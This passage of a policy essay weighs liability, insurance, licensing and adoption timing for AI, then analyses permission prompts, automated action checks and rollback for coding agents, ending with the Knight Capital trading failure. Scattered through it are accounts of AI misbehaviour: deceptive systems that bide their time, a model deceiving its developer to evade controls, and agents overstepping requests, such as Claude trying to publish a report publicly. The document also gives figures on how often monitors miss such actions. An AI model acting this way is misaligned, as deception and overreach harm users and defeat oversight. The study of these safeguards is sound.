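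Strict liability still does little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Weil would therefore make developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that sum among the victims, awarding each a further $20 million in punitive damages. These damages are for a disaster that did not happen, unlike the damages multiplier, which makes up for lawsuits that nobody brings. The court collects them while the company can still pay.

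The right amount depends on how often near misses occur. If there are N of them for every catastrophe of size H, the developer faces the full expected cost only if each near miss costs it H/N. For a catastrophe of $1 trillion, that gives:

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Damages needed for each near miss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 500 | $2 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion |

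The $2 billion in Weil's example is therefore enough only if about 500 near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil accepts that the scheme would fail if near misses were rare, but sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

The system in the clinical trial gave itself away in pursuit of a small goal. Weil points out that a system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to achieve something bigger, so the most dangerous systems might produce the fewest near misses. Weil also concedes that developers might fix the faults that lead to small lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely.

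American courts would also have to change their practice. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts could make the change, but prefers legislation because developers would then know the rules before the first case.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never occurred. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before any system has failed. This is a good reply, although jurors who have just heard about one failure may overestimate the risk of another.

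Heavy liability could also stop useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Weil answers that liability discourages AI only when its risks become comparable to its benefits, and that subsidies can reward developers for benefits to other people. That is correct if the subsidies are large enough. Otherwise, as Henry and colleagues showed for other products, a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit will be too cautious.

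Some harms fall outside the scheme. If a developer publishes a model's weights and this helps its rivals catch up, a third company may respond by rushing out a dangerous product. No court would hold the first developer liable for that, so Weil accepts that publishing weights may need direct regulation.

### Insurance and capital posted in advance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could not release its model unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital to insure itself. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and prior regulation.

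*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's supervision reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout finds much that insurers could correct in advanced AI. Developers are racing for market share, many founders are overconfident, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors. But a broad requirement to insure against every kind of AI harm would make poor use of insurers, because customers and competition already give companies some reason to prevent small failures in their products.

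Trout proposes that AI developers be required to buy insurance for catastrophes only, from a single specialised insurer. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, so each developer would have a stake in the others' safety. The law would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

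The market has not moved in this direction. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Tran reports that major insurers are also piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. These are the smaller, more predictable losses that Trout thinks least need an insurer's supervision.

The money could also come from investors. Buyers of a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. Some people hope the price of such bonds would show how dangerous investors think AI is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) questions this, because developers know far more about the risk than the bonds' buyers would. It also describes a rule under which the rest of the industry would pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. This would compensate more victims and give developers a reason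 to watch each other, but only for disasters that the industry could survive.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives another reason why the size of a disaster may not deter anyone. Two rivals are racing to release a very powerful AI system, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Release costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose D, whoever caused the disaster. The winner therefore expects

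πV − (1 − π)D − I

while the loser expects −(1 − π)D. The difference between them is πV − I, which does not contain D. A rival that holds back gives up the prize without avoiding the risk, so a larger possible disaster gives it no reason to wait.

Suppose release costs $10 billion and is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each side $500 billion. The rivals will race once the prize is worth more than about $11 billion. When the losses on both sides are counted, release is worthwhile for society only once the prize is worth $122 billion.

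Tan would require every developer to deposit capital, before release, in a fund it cannot touch. Only the developer that releases an unsafe system loses its deposit, while a disaster also hurts its rivals, so the deposit affects the decision in a way that the disaster does not. The deposit has to be 2D, or $1 trillion in this example, to make the rivals wait as long as society would want. A deposit of $100 billion would raise the prize at which they race only from $11 billion to $22 billion. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers the method most useful for severe disasters that people would survive. Even then, a developer might sacrifice its deposit if losing the race seemed worse, so Tan would also share the prize with the loser.

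The fund must take the money before an extinction, because no court would be left to order payment afterwards. Under Tan's proposal, a developer would therefore forfeit its deposit for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. This makes the scheme a form of prior approval with a very large fine for ignoring it. In Tan's equations, however, the developer is charged when its system is unsafe, which is equivalent to charging it for lacking a certificate only if the certifier never makes a mistake.

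### What a licensing office would have to know

Insurers and certifiers would both need to judge a model before release, but a public agency could do this instead. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest models should need permission twice, before a large training run and again before release. Permission to train matters because a model could do harm inside the company or be stolen before release. The report recommends that governments seriously consider such a system, but lists several measures they should pursue before applying it to advanced models.

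Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell weighed the drug-agency model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under this model, which they call approval regulation, a developer must carry out a minimum set of experiments, and the licence depends on the results. They found that AI fits the model badly in several ways. The product is hard to define when a developer keeps changing it and deployers build on it. Reviewers may not know which harms to look for, and the harm can spread beyond the people who chose to use the product. A drug trial, by contrast, usually tests a fixed dose in patients with a known disease. Carpenter and Ezell still thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules could make licensing more workable.

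A review can be worthwhile even if it misses most dangerous models, provided the possible loss is large enough. In Weil's example, an AI model has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss is $2 billion. Suppose a review takes three months, each month of delay costs society $100 million, and the reviewers never block a safe model. The delay costs $300 million, so the review is worthwhile if it catches more than 15 per cent of dangerous models. If the worst outcome were a loss of $10 billion, even a perfect review would prevent only $20 million of expected harm, which is less than the cost of the delay. This supports requiring licences for the few models that could do enormous damage and allowing the rest to be released without one.

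An agency that relied on the developer's own tests might catch very little. The FAA had five years to examine the 737 MAX and still did not understand the software that caused the crashes. A licence requirement at least gives the developer a reason to produce evidence, because it cannot sell the model without a licence. Figueroa and colleagues found that firms may not look for harm without such a threat.

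Licensing also works only where the law applies, and a developer might move abroad. Liability has a similar weakness, because a court may be unable to collect from a foreign company with no local assets. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

Economists disagree about whether a delay would help regulators learn what AI does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if it does, some industries would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen, and their confidence grows at the same rate however many industries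 have switched. The best policy in the model is to start with the least dangerous industries and add others as confidence grows.

In their illustration, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries using the technology could not give it up, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that only 3 per cent of industries should have switched after 20 years, and 29 per cent after 30.

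If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement favours slower adoption in the model because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up only a small part of its enormous future benefits. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

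Companies would adopt the technology too soon because they ignore some of the damage. The government could correct this by taxing use of the technology, with higher rates in more dangerous industries. If it could not set separate taxes, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a fixed date and let the others choose whether to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman are less confident in charging companies after a disaster. By then, every industry able to switch back would have done so, and the charge would no longer change anyone's behaviour. Companies might therefore not believe that the government would impose it.

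Gans accepts most of this reasoning but changes the assumption about learning. In Gans's model, harm comes to light only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each of two periods, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight that society puts on the second period. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt in full at once when

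μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the damage is 30 in each of two periods that count equally. Without a chance to learn, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33 per cent. If use reveals the harm and society can then stop, the limit rises to 50 per cent.

If adoption is irreversible, the answer depends on how promising the technology looks:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best initial adoption with no learning | Best initial adoption if use reveals harm |
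|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 35% | None | 46% |

*Adoption is irreversible in every row. (Gans's draft contains slips in the algebra for both cases, so these figures and the formula above come from the payoffs in the model.)*

Someone optimistic about AI should adopt it a little less than they otherwise would, to limit any mistake that can't be undone, while someone moderately pessimistic should adopt it more than they otherwise would, to learn more about its effects.

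Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, and waiting for the public to find out would be reckless. They are much less useful for learning how chatbots affect students over several years, because teachers and students change their behaviour in response. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of a change that may be impossible to reverse. If the change is irreversible, it makes sense to try the technology in some schools first, which is closer to Gans's partial adoption than to waiting.

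A regulator may not know how quickly developers learn, and developers who disagree with the regulator have little reason to reveal it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result under this uncertainty, and finds that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on the amount of experimentation can achieve it. A limited release works similarly, but copies of published weights would escape the limit.

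Regulators have to act quickly to use any of these methods. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, before a government could have set a tax or drawn up a list of dangerous industries.

### What the law requires

The main laws combine these approaches. They seldom require an official to approve a model before its release.

| Measure | Before release | Afterwards | Type |
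|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | Monitoring, fines, withdrawal | Mixed, mainly prior |
| EU AI Act: most capable general models | Risk assessment and notice to the Commission, but no permission | Incident reports, fines, withdrawal | Mixed |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Damages for defective products | Later |
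| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Nothing | Easier proof in claims for damages | Later |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plan and model report | Incident reports, penalties | Mixed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plan | Incident reports, penalties | Mixed |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Orders to correct or suspend | Mixed, mainly prior |

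The European Union's AI Act requires prior checks mainly for what it calls high-risk systems. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers requirements including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider does the assessment itself. AI in medical devices and some other regulated products often needs an outside assessor.

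These duties are not yet in force. The list of high-risk uses was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation in July gave businesses more time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Bauer gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which is consistent with the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), where the Act takes full effect in 2028. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.

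Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only postponed the problem. Bauer's concern is that the Act requires the people overseeing a system to be able to override it, but an inspector can see only that a company has assigned and trained them. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which excessive trust in the AI accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made when using it.

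The Act does not require permission to release a general model, however powerful. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them and require them to withdraw a model. Europe therefore requires a fuller prior check for software that ranks job applicants than for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The check on hiring software is partly justified because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and so rarely sue. But withdrawal is a weak safeguard when a model could cause a catastrophe or when its weights have already been published.

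Victims in Europe should soon find it easier to sue. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that go on the market after that date. Bauer explains that courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. Courts will also be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

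This deals directly with harm that is hard to trace, though a developer can try to disprove the presumption. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance or hold enough capital to pay damages. In most cases a producer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the directive does little about the unknown dangers that worry Weil. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence in other claims for damages. Bauer reports that no replacement is planned.

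China relies more on checks before launch. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration reviews these services before launch, and it had registered 302 by the end of 2024. The rules do not cover systems a company uses only internally. They also deal mostly with what a chatbot tells the public, so registration is poor evidence that a model could not cause a catastrophe.

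American policy has moved away from federal checks on AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that December told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. By then, California had passed SB 53, which makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new advanced model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

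California also requires developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. One kind, close to Weil's near miss, is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report it even if nobody is harmed. Failing to report can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law does not charge the developer for the risk itself, for which it would pay $2 billion in Weil's example.

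## AI agents at work: approve each action, or let them run and review

The choice between prior approval and later review arises when a model is released and again each time it acts. An AI agent is a program in which a model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Its user can approve each one beforehand, or let the agent run and then inspect, correct or undo what it did.

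A permission prompt is prior approval for a single action. The agent shows the action it is about to take and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Reading the finished code is a form of later review, but it can miss a lot because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code. For example, an agent that deletes a database while fixing a bug may still deliver a working fix.

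### What people do when an agent asks

Much of the data on permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic published the data in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check by default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed.

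The 97 per cent approval rate is compatible with careful review. If only one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. But a plan gives the user something to judge, while most products ask for approval by showing a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks this among the least informative ways to ask. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

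Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

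The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers on a real project. People who click quickly get through more prompts, which may also explain part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. The headline figures cover only commands that a reviewer ought to refuse, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

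Among sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence has a different weakness, because nobody assigned users to the two methods at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, quotes an engineer who normally uses the automated check but approves each step by hand when working on live systems. If many people do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if both methods work equally well.

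The experiment still fits what other researchers have found. A programmer who checks an agent's commands mostly loses time, whereas a drug official may lean towards refusal for fear of blame. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who keep approving an agent's actions may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust.

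Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead to less review than requiring it occasionally, because users may turn the prompts off.

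Experienced users appear to supervise agents instead of approving each action. They turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* they also interrupt the agent more often. This works as long as someone is watching and can notice the agent's mistakes before they do damage.

### An automated check before each action

Anthropic's auto mode replaces approval prompts with a second AI model that examines an action before it happens and can block it. This is still prior approval, but nobody has to wait for a person to answer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions as a result. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

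Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions skip the check, including reading and searching files, which changes nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the checking model. Auto mode therefore leaves the most easily reversed actions to later review and requires prior approval for much of the rest.

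The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The FAA lacked this protection when it relied on Boeing's own account of MCAS.

The check has two stages. In a quick first pass, the model has instructions to block an action if in doubt. Anthropic tried this pass on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of them. It also missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. The second stage takes a slower look at whatever the first pass blocked. Adding it cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17 per cent.

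These results predate the experiment with paid testers, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. The check performed worse here than in that experiment, but these results come from real mistakes by agents rather than planted commands. The sample is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated systems made similar mistakes when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed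 within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. A permission usually covers a type of action or a place where the agent may act, while the user has a particular task in mind.

Anthropic acknowledged that a 17 per cent miss rate is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

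### What an agent can take back

The alternative to stopping a harmful action is to reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by how reversible they are.

| Class | What reversal requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact opposite action | Creating a file, switching on a setting |
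| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable | Sending a correction to an email, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy at a tolerable cost | A settled payment, deletion of the only copy of some data |

Whether an action is reversible can depend on preparation and timing. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, but the deletion is easy to reverse if the agent made a backup. A correction may repair a misleading email if it arrives before anyone acts on the original, but it cannot make the recipients forget a secret. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped it. Otherwise, someone could have deleted the page within a minute, but not any copies that other people had already made.

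Snapshots are the simplest form of rollback. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's working memory and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can return to an earlier point with a note on what went wrong. *AgentRewind* restores changed and deleted files and removes new ones, but it cannot undo anything outside the workspace, such as a request to another company's server.

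In a test by Zhuang and colleagues on 82 engineering assignments, agents that could rewind completed more assignments than agents that carried on regardless, started over, or had every action reviewed for safety first. With the stronger of the two models, agents under safety review completed markedly fewer assignments than agents with no review. The test measured completed assignments, not the harm each method prevented.

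Restoring files is not enough to undo a task that has affected the outside world. Zhai and colleagues propose returning to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, reversing or compensating for actions after that point where possible, and keeping the work before it. In tests with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting again and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. But an agent that returns to an earlier point may repeat what it has already done. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that under current rollback systems a restored agent can make the same payment twice.

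Rollback also requires somebody to notice the mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. Someone or something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but the response never removed the error. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

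These figures probably make recovery look worse than it is. Runs in which an agent noticed and corrected its mistake would usually have succeeded, so they would not be in the sample. Another limitation is that an AI model did the classification. Still, the study shows that a saved copy does not help much if the agent restores it and then follows the same bad plan.

There is little other evidence on how well agents recover. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used. That count includes correcting an agent's memory and unwinding a half-finished task, as well as reversing an effect on the outside world, which is the hardest and rarest of the three. The survey does not cover the whole field,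 but its searches specifically targeted work on rollback.

Public descriptions of agent systems also rarely explain how the systems recover from mistakes. Of the 63 research papers, technical guides and similar documents examined in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools, 37 how the system recorded its actions, and only two how it recovered from mistakes. Some developers may have recovery methods that they do not describe. Shi and DiFranzo argue for placing human checks just before actions that are hard to reverse, since a check is too late after the agent has made a payment or sent a message.

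Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tried to automate this idea. Their system looks for a way to undo each proposed change, using a hand-written list of which actions reverse which, and blocks the change if it can't find a good enough one. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the largest gains came from weaker models working for the airline. Stronger models often did worse with the system, and one model's score in the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores do not measure how much harm the system prevented, but they do show that banning irreversible actions can make agents worse at their tasks, since some customers ask for things that can't be undone.

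### What a check on one action is worth

A user who already reviews an agent's work afterwards has to decide whether to check actions beforehand as well. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and H the size of the harm. Later review notices a share d of harmful actions in time to reverse them. Reversal costs k, the undo cost, and removes a share r of the harm. (Earlier, r stood for the probability of a good outcome.)

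If later review misses a harmful action, the loss is H. If it notices the action, the loss is (1 − r)H + k. The average loss per action is therefore

p[(1 − d)H + d((1 − r)H + k)] = p[H(1 − dr) + dk]

A prior check that catches a share a of harmful actions prevents that share of the loss. It is worth adding if its cost per action is less than

a · p · [H(1 − dr) + dk]

The cost includes the reviewer's time, the delay and the good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks. The formula assumes that reversing a harmful action is worth the undo cost, which was also the condition for ending a bad trial.

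Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action does $10,000 of damage, and undoing one costs $100. Later review detects 90 per cent of harmful actions in time and can reverse 90 per cent of the damage. These numbers are invented, but the catch rates of 13.6 and 89 per cent come from Anthropic's experiment. The middle row of the table uses lower figures from Wang and colleagues, with problems noticed in 31 per cent of cases and 37 per cent of the harm reversible.

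| How well later review works | Most a human check should cost | Most an automated check should cost |
|---|---|---|
| d = 90%, r = 90% | $0.27 | $1.77 |
| d = 31%, r = 37% | $1.21 | $7.91 |
| Nothing noticed in time or reversed | $1.36 | $8.90 |

*Limits per action. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, each would be a tenth as large.*

At $100 an hour, 27 cents pays for about ten seconds of a programmer's time, which may be enough to click a button but not to work out what a complicated command does. After 50 prompts, when the catch rate is down to 5 per cent, each review is worth less than four seconds, so habitual clicking is seldom worth its cost. Careful human review can be, because a reviewer who caught 95 per cent of harmful actions could justify spending more than a minute on each prompt.

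Asking a person to approve every action that the automated check has already allowed would achieve very little. In the experiment, people stopped only six dangerous commands that the check had missed. At that rate, the extra approval is worth about one cent per action if later review works well, and less than six cents if nothing can be undone.

Human review is more useful when it is selective. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them irreversible, and each approval prompt costs 50 cents of the user's time. With no automated check, prompts for all 1,000 actions would cost $500 and prevent about $325 of expected harm. Prompts for only the 50 irreversible actions would cost $25 and prevent $68. They could prevent more than that, because users are likely to read 50 prompts more carefully than 1,000. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could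 recover from an action.

The same reasoning applies to how cautious an automated check should be. If each wrongly blocked action costs $5 in lost time, Anthropic's second stage saves about 40 cents per action by wrongly blocking far fewer. But it also lets more harmful actions through, which costs about 21 cents per action if later review works well and $1.04 if nothing is reversible. The second stage is therefore worth using for most actions, but the more cautious first stage alone would be better for irreversible ones.

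Some users already divide their work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at a health technology company who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and a company whose engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The formula treats the risk of each action as independent, but copies of one agent, with the same model and instructions, may all go wrong in the same way. Suppose 1,000 copies each take one action that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of harm. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one copy will do harm, and somebody can deal with it. If they share every mistake, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nothing happens and a 1 in 1,000 chance that together they do $10 million of harm.

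The average loss is $10,000 in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. But a company with $1 million could pay for an isolated mistake and not for the shared one, which makes it judgment-proof when liability matters most. Its reviewers would also be overwhelmed. If they could deal with only 50 of the 1,000 harmful actions in time, d would fall from 90 to 5 per cent, and the most that a check should cost would rise to $1.30 for a human check and $8.50 for an automated one.

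An automated prior check that misjudges one copy's action will probably misjudge the same action from the other 999, so a catch rate of 89 per cent may mean that it usually stops all the copies and occasionally stops none. A simple limit on how much the agents can spend or delete in an hour is less likely to fail at the same time, because it does not depend on a model's judgement.

One advantage of shared mistakes is that watching a few copies can reveal what the rest would do. A company can start ten agents, review their work and then start the others. This small, reversible trial will miss a mistake if the first ten never meet the conditions that cause it.

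### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, tried a gradual start of this kind in 2012. Its software, which sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, contained no AI but acted much faster than people could review its actions. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

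From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers in stages, to prepare for a new trading service at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one server. That server still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same switch that had once turned that function on. Installing the code in stages did not expose the problem, because no orders used the switch until the service opened on 1 August.

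That morning, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the step that signaled the old function when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unintended stock positions and lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved prices, so some other investors paid more than they otherwise would have and some paid less.

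Knight had several forms of later review, but none worked. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that the unwanted positions were growing. The screen could not stop the orders, it fell behind when trading was heavy, and Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. So d, the share noticed in time, was close to zero, even though people noticed the problem at once.

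Knight's technicians were guessing at the cause while losses grew by an average of $10 million a minute. They tried to roll back by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began to run the old function too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight. The formula leaves out this risk because it assumes that an attempt to undo an action costs k and never adds to the harm.

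More liability would probably not have helped, because Knight was already bearing a huge loss. The SEC (2013) added a penalty of $12 million, less than 3 per cent of that loss. A small prior check might have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that Knight could have found the missing server if a second technician had checked the installation. A $100 check would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of this size in every 4.6 million installations.

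### A check on every order

American brokers already had to check orders before sending them. The SEC had adopted a rule on this in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's loss. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that appear to be duplicates, or whose price or size is out of line.

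The government sets the standard, and the broker's own software, not an official, applies it to each order. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a person may do the checking only if people also handle the whole trade by hand. If an electronic system helps carry out the trade, the check must be automated, because errors in fast systems "can rapidly compound" and spread from one firm to others. For later review, the rule also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades and that the broker review its controls at least once a year.

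Knight had automated checks, but they examined orders before the orders reached the faulty program, and nothing compared the program's input with its output. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. A control on prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did. To stop a runaway program, a check has to come after the last point where the program can go wrong and before the order reaches the market.

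The rule left Knight to judge whether its controls were good enough. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule, without asking what would happen if the order program failed. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses in its other systems.
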